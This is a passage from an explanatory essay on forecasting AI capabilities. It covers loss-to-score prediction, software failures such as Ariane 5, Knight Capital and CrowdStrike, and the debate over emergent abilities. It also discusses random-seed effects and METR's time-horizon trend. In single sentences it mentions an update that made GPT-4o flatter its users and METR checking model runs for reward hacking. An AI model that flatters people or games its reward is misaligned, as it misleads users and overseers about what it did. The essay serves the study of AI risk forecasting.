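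Hu and colleagues tested how well average loss predicts a model's score on each task. The standard method fits an S-shaped curve from one to the other. They gave it the true future loss, so none of its error came from forecasting loss, and it still missed the scores by an average of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. Their own predictor, a small neural network that used the loss on individual tokens and scores from the first fifth of a training run, missed by 1.99 points. Another version, which used only the earlier scores, beat the standard method on nine of the ten benchmarks they reported separately. Past measurements of a skill are therefore the best place to look for a trend in it. Errors of two to four points would fit well within a 10-point margin. However, these are average errors, and a safety margin has to cover the worst one. They also come from models far smaller than today's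 leading ones.

The argument from predictable loss to predictable danger also requires that each dangerous ability depend on loss or compute in a way that developers know in advance and that stays the same in the next model. There is some support for part of this. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal. So a stable relationship may exist, but developers could still be unable to tell what abilities to expect at a loss that no model has reached. They also change their data between models, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect the abilities that reinforcement learning adds, such as those it added to o3.

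Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, avoid some of these difficulties by studying thousands of models that had completed all their training. They estimated the limit that 98 per cent of models score below at each level of pretraining compute, then checked it against models from the following months. The estimate held to within 2 percentage points on four of six tests, but newer models kept exceeding it on difficult mathematics. Further training also greatly improves a pretrained model's mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a new training recipe could raise the limit without any extra compute.

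This result is good evidence that many abilities follow compute closely for months at a time, but weaker evidence about the next, larger model, because the comparison included only amounts of compute that both the older and the newer models covered.

The safety-margin plan therefore works best for an ability that someone already measures, that weaker models show to some degree, and that developers are not about to boost with a new kind of training. Hacking and many other skills with established tests mostly meet these conditions.

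## The case that ordinary software carries the same risks

People who hold the third view think that static software and learning systems differ much less than the terms suggest, and that ordinary software behaves worse than the other two views imply. Fixed programs fail when the world around them changes, and small updates have caused huge losses within an hour. Programs also keep growing for as long as people use them, while most AI models on sale keep the same weights until the next release.

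### Unchanged code on a new rocket

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the launch sequence. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to guidance software that was almost the same as software that had worked well on Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

One part of that software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 moves sideways much faster early in flight than Ariane 4, so the number was too large. The specification required the guidance unit to shut down after any such error, and it did. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then processed an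 error code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The calculation had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. The requirement had saved time on earlier Arianes if a countdown stopped. Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three because they thought physical limits or wide margins made an overflow impossible. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

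A frozen model can fail in the same way. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training. This assumes that the model will be used on similar examples, which is often false.

The reply is that people can at least work out the limits of written code. A 16-bit integer has an exact maximum, and an engineer can compare it with the speeds expected of a new rocket. Lions wanted suppliers of critical devices to declare such limits. Each repair in *Ariane 501* (1996), a summary by the European Space Agency, also deals with an identified cause. One repair, for example, switches the calculation off after lift-off. The developer of a language model can't declare its limits like this, because nobody has a list of the inputs that make it fail. Nobody would have thought to put "solidgoldmagikarp"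 on such a list for GPT-3. Still, Ariane's engineers lost the rocket even though they could have worked out the limit.

### Two updates that went wrong

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an update to its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight meant to replace that code, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

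When the market opened, orders carrying the signal activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but it no longer did, because in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares, without retesting Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails about a Power Peg error before trading began, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

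The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 affected far more people. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends Falcon new rules for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for about five months because every rule of that type, including those the company had tested, accepted anything in the last field.

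On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that made its Falcon security software look for a twenty-first value when there were only 20. Falcon read beyond the end of its data and crashed Windows. A checking tool had approved the rule because it assumed there would be 21 values, and CrowdStrike had not tried the rule on a small group of computers first.

Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's 2024 software update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows, according to *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024). These included computers at airlines, banks and emergency services. Delta Air Lines (2024) cancelled 7,000 flights and estimated that it lost about $380 million in revenue and incurred $170 million in expenses, while saving $50 million on fuel. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost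 about $5.4 billion, according to Fortune (2024). GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, attributes the outage to human error in *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) and calls it potentially one of the largest in history.

Falcon contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike says the rules are separate from them. It also classes the rules as configuration data, so Falcon's behaviour changed without anyone changing its code. The line between static software and other software is less clear than the definition suggests, because a program that takes instructions from a data file can behave differently each time the file changes.

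These cases show that ordinary software can fail suddenly and on a large scale. Much of the damage came from how widely people depended on the software. The same mistake in a program with a thousand users would have been a nuisance. A tax office that ran Falcon on its computers would have had to close for the day whether it calculated tax bills with handwritten code or a language model.

### What a readable list of changes is worth

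One reply is that updates to a learning system are harder to contain. Machine-learning engineers have a saying that changing anything changes everything. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which customers will repay a loan, using their income, the age of their account and the number of payments they have missed. If the bank starts recording income differently and retrains the model, the weights on the other two inputs may change as well, because training sets all the weights together to find the combination that predicts best. Adding or removing an input, or changing the training settings, can have the same effect.

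Ordinary code can also have hidden connections between its parts. When Knight Capital moved its counting function, it broke an unused feature, and the fault went unnoticed for seven years. But investigators could identify the change that caused it. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote a check for the missing value on the day of the crash. They also used it to confirm that no other type of rule, on any platform, had the wrong number of values.

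If an update makes a language model flatter its users, as one did to GPT-4o in 2025, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. But the developer can't compare the two sets of weights and read what else the update changed, as a programmer can with two versions of source code.

However, readable code did not prevent either disaster. It mainly helped afterwards, when people had to diagnose and repair the faults. Beforehand, both companies depended on tests and procedures, as model developers do. The SEC thought a second person checking the servers could have prevented Knight's losses, and CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages. Both precautions would also work for a new model.

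Going back to an old version may even be simpler with a model than with ordinary software, because a checkpoint restores all the old weights at once. When Knight Capital's staff tried to revert their software, they removed one change but left another in place, so old code kept receiving a signal whose meaning had changed.

### Software that has to keep growing

In the late 1960s, the computer scientist Manny Lehman began studying how large programs change. He eventually proposed eight laws of software evolution. *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) lists them in their 1996 form. The laws cover programs that deal with people or some part of the real world. They don't apply to a program that only has to meet a fixed specification, such as one that sorts a list of numbers, because such a program is either correct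 or not and has no reason to change.

Lehman's laws of software evolution apply to a tax calculator, because governments keep changing taxes. The first law is that such a program becomes progressively less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Another is that it grows more complex as they change it, unless they work to prevent this. A third is that they must keep adding features to keep its users satisfied. If Lehman was right, programs normally gain abilities over time, and few useful ones stay static for long. The first law seems to apply to frozen models too, because their knowledge stops at a cut-off date while the world keeps changing.

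The evidence for the laws is mixed. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues examined two decades of changes to glibc, a library of basic functions used in most Linux systems, and found that some of the laws may not hold for it. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) similarly concludes that programs do not always become more complex. But glibc's history illustrates the first law well. In 1992 the developers of Linux were unhappy with how the library was developing, so they made their own version. Most Linux systems returned to the official one after 1996, by which time it had adapted to their needs.

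Lehman's laws are good evidence that ordinary software changes a great deal, but they do not show that it gains skills its developers never worked on. Programmers usually add abilities to ordinary software on purpose, because someone asked for them. The program's complexity may cause a new function to malfunction or break an old one, but it won't give a tax calculator the ability to write malware. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking, by contrast, was a side effect of general improvements.

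### A frozen model can still gain abilities

If a released model is frozen, each version looks much like any other fixed product. In one respect it is more stable than CrowdStrike's Falcon, which the company can reconfigure remotely in real time, as Cho and colleagues note.

The trouble with this argument is that a model's abilities can change while its weights stay fixed. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much developers could improve a trained model at little cost, for example by giving it better prompts, tools and scaffolds, or by having it produce several answers and picking the best. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

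Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on a test, and 50 per cent with a search engine. If the model would need five times the training compute to score 50 per cent without the search engine, the search engine has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and a technique that helps a lot on one test may do little on another. Some of the techniques also involved fine-tuning, which does change the weights, although it typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe models from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being told to,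 so a prompt that asks for it probably adds less than it once did. Even so, systems can still improve with fixed weights, and agents that save notes on their own work have another way to do so.

People can also improve ordinary programs without changing their code. A browser extension, for example, adds features to a browser, but someone had to write those features into the extension. The instruction to "think step by step" contains no mathematics, so the mathematical skill it brings out must already be in the model.

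### Should regulators presume that the risks are familiar?

In 2021 the US Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on the risks of AI. *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), an article from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, describes a response from Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci of Johns Hopkins University. They wanted NIST to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that the risks of AI are extensions of the risks of other technology, meaning that NIST would accept this until someone proved otherwise.

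Grotto argues that AI systems will work alongside and inside ordinary ones, so it makes little sense to manage their risks separately. He also points out that credit scores could be biased long before lenders used AI, and that the law already has ways to decide who pays when an automated machine causes an accident.

The presumption is sensible for many failures, including most that a tax office would face. But Grotto and his colleagues accept that AI poses some new challenges, such as in computer security. Security specialists normally catalogue each flaw in a program and rate how serious it is, and then the maker issues a patch. An attacker can fool a face-recognition model with slightly distorted images, but this weakness may be part of how the model learned to recognise faces, in which case there may be no single mistake to patch.

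Tan and colleagues agree that older lists of software risks overlap with the concerns about machine learning, particularly on reliability, safety and security. But they point out that the older lists mostly cover risks to the organisation that makes the software. In one list of 12 risks, only safety concerns the effects on users or society, and in another list of 64, only two concern users. If regulators simply extended these lists to cover AI, they could miss much of the harm to the public.

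Tan and colleagues also think that learned behaviour creates new risks. Their list is little help in judging what share of all risks are new, because they chose to focus on those that machine learning creates or makes worse.

Grotto's presumption concerns what kinds of risk to expect, not whether a system is safe. The Ariane inquiry criticised engineers for treating software as correct until it was shown to be faulty, and recommended treating it as faulty until it was shown to be correct. A regulator could follow both by starting from the familiar risks and requiring a developer to show that it has dealt with them.

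### Which differences are of degree and which are of kind

Static software and learning systems differ mostly in degree. Both can fail in new conditions, and updates to either can have side effects. Retraining probably spreads those effects more widely than editing code does, though edits to a large, old program can spread them almost as widely. Ordinary software can also contain dangers nobody has noticed. GAO compares the CrowdStrike outage with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers breached several US government networks through a widely used network-management program.

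Ordinary software and learning systems currently seem to differ in kind in how people can investigate them. An engineer can trace a fault in written code to a particular instruction, remove it, and search for others like it. Developers have no reliable way to do this with a model's weights, though better methods for interpreting networks could reduce this to a difference of degree.

The other difference is where abilities come from. Ariane's guidance unit shut down and Falcon crashed, so neither gained a new ability. Knight's router sent orders, as it was built to do, but didn't stop. Power Peg is the closest example to a hidden ability, because it went unused for nine years before a signal activated it. But a programmer had written it, and Knight knew it was there and had planned to delete it. A general-purpose model can acquire a skill that nobody wrote or asked for, so its developer may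 not know the skill exists.

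## Do new abilities appear suddenly, or does the measurement make them seem to?

Developers may get some warning of a skill they don't know about if earlier models had a weaker form of it. In 2022, researchers published graphs suggesting that earlier models often did not. Small models scored no better than chance on a test, while larger ones scored far better. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of each jump came from a change in the models and how much came from the scoring method.

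### Abilities that only the larger models had

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these results. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As compute increases, scores stay close to random guessing over a wide range and then rise well above it. Their main examples came from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

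GPT-3's sudden improvement at three-digit addition was one of them. On a broader arithmetic test, GPT-3's score first rose above zero at 13 billion weights and LaMDA's at 68 billion.

Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing gets 25 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues report that Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30 per cent, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. It is unclear from these scores whether performance jumped or rose steadily in between, because Wei and colleagues list no Gopher model between 7 billion and 280 billion weights, and the larger of those two used about 43 times as much compute as the smaller.

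The history of a third test, Word in Context, is better evidence that these changes are hard to foresee. A model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that the design was at fault and that a model of similar size that read text in both directions might do better. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, later scored above chance without that change.

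A model's abilities depended on more than its size, however. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be one reason. An ability that first appears at a certain size in one model family may therefore appear in a much smaller model from another.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

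Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, so its chance of getting any one token right rises smoothly. But many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If the model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, its chance of getting the point is about p^L.

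With an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Counting wrong tokens shows steady progress down the whole table, while marking whole answers shows almost none at first and then a skill that seems to appear suddenly. The formula assumes that a mistake on one token does not affect the next. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false, but they found that the formula matches the published graphs well enough. It also makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less dramatic. If every answer had three digits, scores of about 1, 8 and 80 per cent at three model sizes would mean that GPT-3 got about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right.

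A short test makes new abilities seem to appear even more suddenly. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of answering each question correctly has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it appears to have no ability. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they marked each answer as either right or wrong, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly on problems whose answers had four or five digits. When they marked the same answers by counting how many tokens a person would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest model got more answers entirely right than chance would explain.

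Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published results for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Out of 39 scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Two all-or-nothing methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on Wei's list. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two methods. But they reasonably point out that with so many combinations of task, scoring method and model family, a few would probably show a jump by chance.

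"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an attempt to produce sudden jumps in ability in image models, where nobody seemed to have reported any. The researchers trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error fell below a cut-off they had chosen, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result by giving credit only when a network classified several handwritten characters in a row correctly.

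These experiments show that scoring can create a jump where progress is smooth, but not that every jump arises this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer went further, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming", but that doesn't follow from the experiments. The researchers already knew where the jumps were when they chose a smoother score, while a forecaster has to choose one beforehand. Some skills, such as breaking into a computer network, also have no single correct answer to compare token by token.

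### When only a complete answer counts

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. In that case, the jump still matters even if a smoother score shows gradual improvement. If one digit of an account number is wrong, for example, the money goes to the wrong account or nowhere.

Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that improves from 80 to 99 per cent on each step goes from completing 11 per cent of attacks to completing 90 per cent. Gradual improvement in the steps does not reduce the harm to victims, but it might help defenders if somebody had measured the steps separately and worked out what would happen when each one became reliable. For safety, the main practical value of Schaeffer's argument is that it makes such forecasts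 possible, but someone must first have thought of the attack and divided it into steps.

A system can also be dangerous when its score is near zero. With a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The danger therefore arises well before the score jumps if attempts take little money or effort and it is obvious when one has worked.

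### Thresholds that remain under other scores

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year before Schaeffer's paper and thought it incomplete. Performance on three of their tasks still jumped when the scoring gave partial credit. But they also measured loss on six tasks and found that it fell even among models that scored no better than chance, which fits Schaeffer's account.

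On the multiple-choice tasks, though, average loss improved smoothly because larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities, which lowered the loss on right and wrong options alike. They began to favour the right options only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose at about the same point, so the smooth curve did not measure knowledge of the answers.

The same thing can happen with the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to remove jumps from LaMDA's results. It takes the probability a model gives each option, subtracts 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, squares the results and adds them up. Lower scores are better. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence will average 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25 per cent gets 0.75. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming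 less confident in its guesses, without gaining any knowledge of the subject.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps that this problem could not explain. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested them on 12 sets of questions, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems, models scored about as well as guessing until their loss fell to roughly 2.2, and then began to improve.

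For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the comparison using the probability the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score measured against 0.75, and the threshold did not change. Snell and colleagues likewise found that MMLU and a test of common sense still showed emergence when scored with probabilities.

Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat up to a threshold, then climbed gradually rather than jumping. This is still a serious problem for forecasters, because they can't tell from the flat stretch where it will end. The loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models will not necessarily reach new thresholds.

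Their results help explain why size was a poor guide in Wei's examples. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether large and trained on less text or small and trained on more. A small model can therefore cross a threshold if its developer trains it for long enough.

Du and colleagues compare their thresholds with grokking, the delayed learning that Steinhardt used as an example of emergence. In grokking, the network stays the same size throughout training, so a gap between model sizes cannot explain the change. Power and colleagues (2022) studied grokking on small, artificial datasets, which a network can memorise, but a language model in pretraining does not usually fit its text that closely. Du and colleagues suggest that it could still fit one pattern in the text, such as addition, long before it has learned the rest.

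*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have also seen sharp changes within single training runs, including in the loss on individual examples and in a network's internal representations. They do not yet have a general way to tell which changes in behaviour come from a new mechanism inside the model. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether emergence in general is real. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends naming the series of models, the test questions and the score before deciding whether there was a jump.

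### The part that luck plays

A number called the random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed. They then tested the networks on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that usually got the longer sums right and a group that usually got them wrong, with few in between.

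As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one network of each size would probably have seen a jump, at a size that depended partly on luck. Networks with too few layers never succeeded, but some networks succeeded at sizes well below the one where success became the most common result. The results still split into successes and failures when Zhao and colleagues replaced whole-answer marking with the loss on each answer's worst token, so the scoring had not created the split.

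Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a small one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They replaced its last layers with random weights and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating the process with 80 different random seeds. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero and others scored 25 per cent or more. All 80 copies of a model three times as large scored around 25 per cent or better on the same mixture. Since guessing gets 25 per cent, the copies of the smaller model differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, which is a much simpler skill than knowing law or chemistry.

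*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary pretraining. It covers five sizes of a model called Pythia, each trained with ten different random seeds. Abilities appeared sharply and at unpredictable times during training, when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task. Zhao and colleagues found that success became more likely with size. The largest of these models had 410 million weights, less than a four-hundredth as many as GPT-3, so luck may matter less in the models that companies sell.

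If luck does matter in large models, a developer who trains one and finds that it lacks a dangerous skill can't conclude that a second model with the same design and data would lack it too. A good forecast would then have to give the probability that the skill appears, and the developer would need several smaller models of each size to estimate it.

### Can anyone predict a jump?

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast skills that small models do not yet show, the kind OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 forecast. They found that models fine-tuned on a task began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that were not, and that more fine-tuning raised that loss further. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and used the trend to estimate the loss at which an ordinary model, with only a few examples in its prompt, would begin to succeed.

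They describe the score as

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where B is roughly what guessing would get, L is the model's pretraining loss, and A is how fast the score rises after the bend. E is the loss at which the bend comes. Fine-tuning raises E, and Snell and colleagues estimated how much it rises with the amount of data.

They made the estimates using models with 3 billion weights and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, they predicted the loss at the bend to within 0.1. These predictions required weak models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the bend on MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, and about half on the other two tests.

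That is little warning compared with the jumps in compute between some models. The largest PaLM model used about 9 times the compute of the next largest, and the largest GPT-3 about 14 times. A developer that took steps of that size could pass the bend before the method gave any sign of it. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance across a much larger increase in compute, but only on problems that the small models could sometimes solve.

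Snell and colleagues also applied their method to APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, got almost nothing right. They predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve the problems at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because they had no Llama 2 model of that size. The method needs training examples of a skill, so it can't be used to predict one that nobody has thought of. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

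Sudden jumps are only one reason forecasts fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of 46 tests (39 per cent). Some of the other 28 tests showed sudden improvements, but on others scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern or had no trend. The remaining 61 per cent is therefore not the share of abilities that emerge suddenly.

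Some of the irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that used a test called CommonsenseQA. Scores rose and fell as models improved in one project but followed a clean trend in the other. The projects differed in several ways, including how many answer options they gave the models. Another test seemed to have no trend in one project because the project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better-designed tests might therefore make some abilities easier to forecast.

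The neural network that Hu and colleagues built in 2026 to predict scores gives a range as well as a single number, which is useful for safety planning. The ranges were meant to contain the true score 80 per cent of the time and did so 77.6 per cent of the time. A developer could use such a range to set a safety margin, but would want a much wider one for a dangerous skill. The standard curves had errors about four times as large on unfamiliar kinds of model as on familiar ones.

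Hu's network needs scores from the first fifth of a training run, so it could warn a developer in time to stop the run, but only after the run has started. If a model's scores on a task are still at chance after the first fifth, the network has little to extrapolate from.

### What studies of pretraining leave out

Almost all of these experiments concern pretraining, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. For example, a threshold in pretraining loss would not distinguish OpenAI's o3 from the much weaker GPT-4o.

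How much this matters depends on the skill. Zhang and colleagues compared models straight after pretraining with the best models developers had made using similar amounts of pretraining compute. The pretrained models scored close to the best on a test of knowledge, but well below the best on hard mathematics and following instructions. Forecasts based on pretraining may therefore work reasonably well for a model's knowledge of a subject like chemistry, but much less well for its ability to carry out a long plan.

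Trying a new training method on small models first may not give a reliable warning either. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks but helped one with 68 billion. Someone who had tested only the small models would have dismissed the method. Other researchers soon got a similar benefit from a model with 11 billion weights and a different design, so the method has no fixed model size at which it starts to help.

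Reinforcement learning might also turn a jump in the score into a real jump in ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and an automatic check rewards a model only if it gets all of them right. A model that gets each step right half the time will probably fail all of its first 100 attempts, so training has no success to reinforce. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will succeed about 11 times, and training can make what it did in those attempts more likely. A moderate difference between two pretrained models could then become a very large one. Developers can reduce this effect by rewarding partial progress. None of the experiments above varied the amount of reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often this happens.

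## How well have forecasters anticipated new models?

Studies of pretraining do not measure what reinforcement learning adds, but a finished model's scores reflect both. Forecasters can therefore plot these scores against release dates and extend the line to future models. Enough of these forecasts have now reached their target dates to compare them with what happened.

### How METR measures a time horizon

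METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, publishes the best-known trend of this kind, which tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is different from how long the model can run, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

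METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives a model six attempts at each task, checks the results for reward hacking, and fits a curve that can be written as

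p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon can reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

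METR plots the logarithm of h against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026, METR recalled that its original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

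### Why the rate matters more than the level

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of five hours. If horizons double every seven months, the horizon reaches about 16 hours after one year and 54 hours after two. If they double every 3.6 months, it reaches about 50 hours after one year and about 510 hours after two.

Suppose a developer wants a safeguard in place before models reach 16 hours. If it assumes the slower rate, it will think it has a year, when at the faster rate it has about six months.

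An error in the level matters less. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of ten, the line would be too high but would have the same slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach any given horizon about a year later than METR's graph shows.

The growth rate in METR's time horizons seems fairly secure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, METR would have underestimated the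 length of the hardest tasks in particular, and the true growth would be faster than its graph shows.

METR has the least data on long tasks. In January 2026 it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. In March METR explained that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older models. By May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added longer tasks.

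METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. METR cautions that this figure, which seems more useful for judging reliability, is not an independent measurement, because the same two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve. Suppose a model has an h of five hours and a β of 1, which gives an 80 per cent horizon of 75 minutes. Its successor is equally good at short tasks but solves a few more very long ones, so the best-fitting curve now has an h of six hours and a β of 0.7. The 80 per cent horizon drops to about 50 minutes, even though the new model is no worse at tasks of any length.

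A more basic problem is that past data may not be enough to choose between forecasts. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies four reasonable models to the later data and finds that they fit equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Tasks that need judgment

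Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these, so the trend might exaggerate progress elsewhere. METR says it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels. A critic in Transformer replies that those comparisons share many of the same faults, such as unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long the tasks take humans, and that developers train their models heavily for all of those tests.

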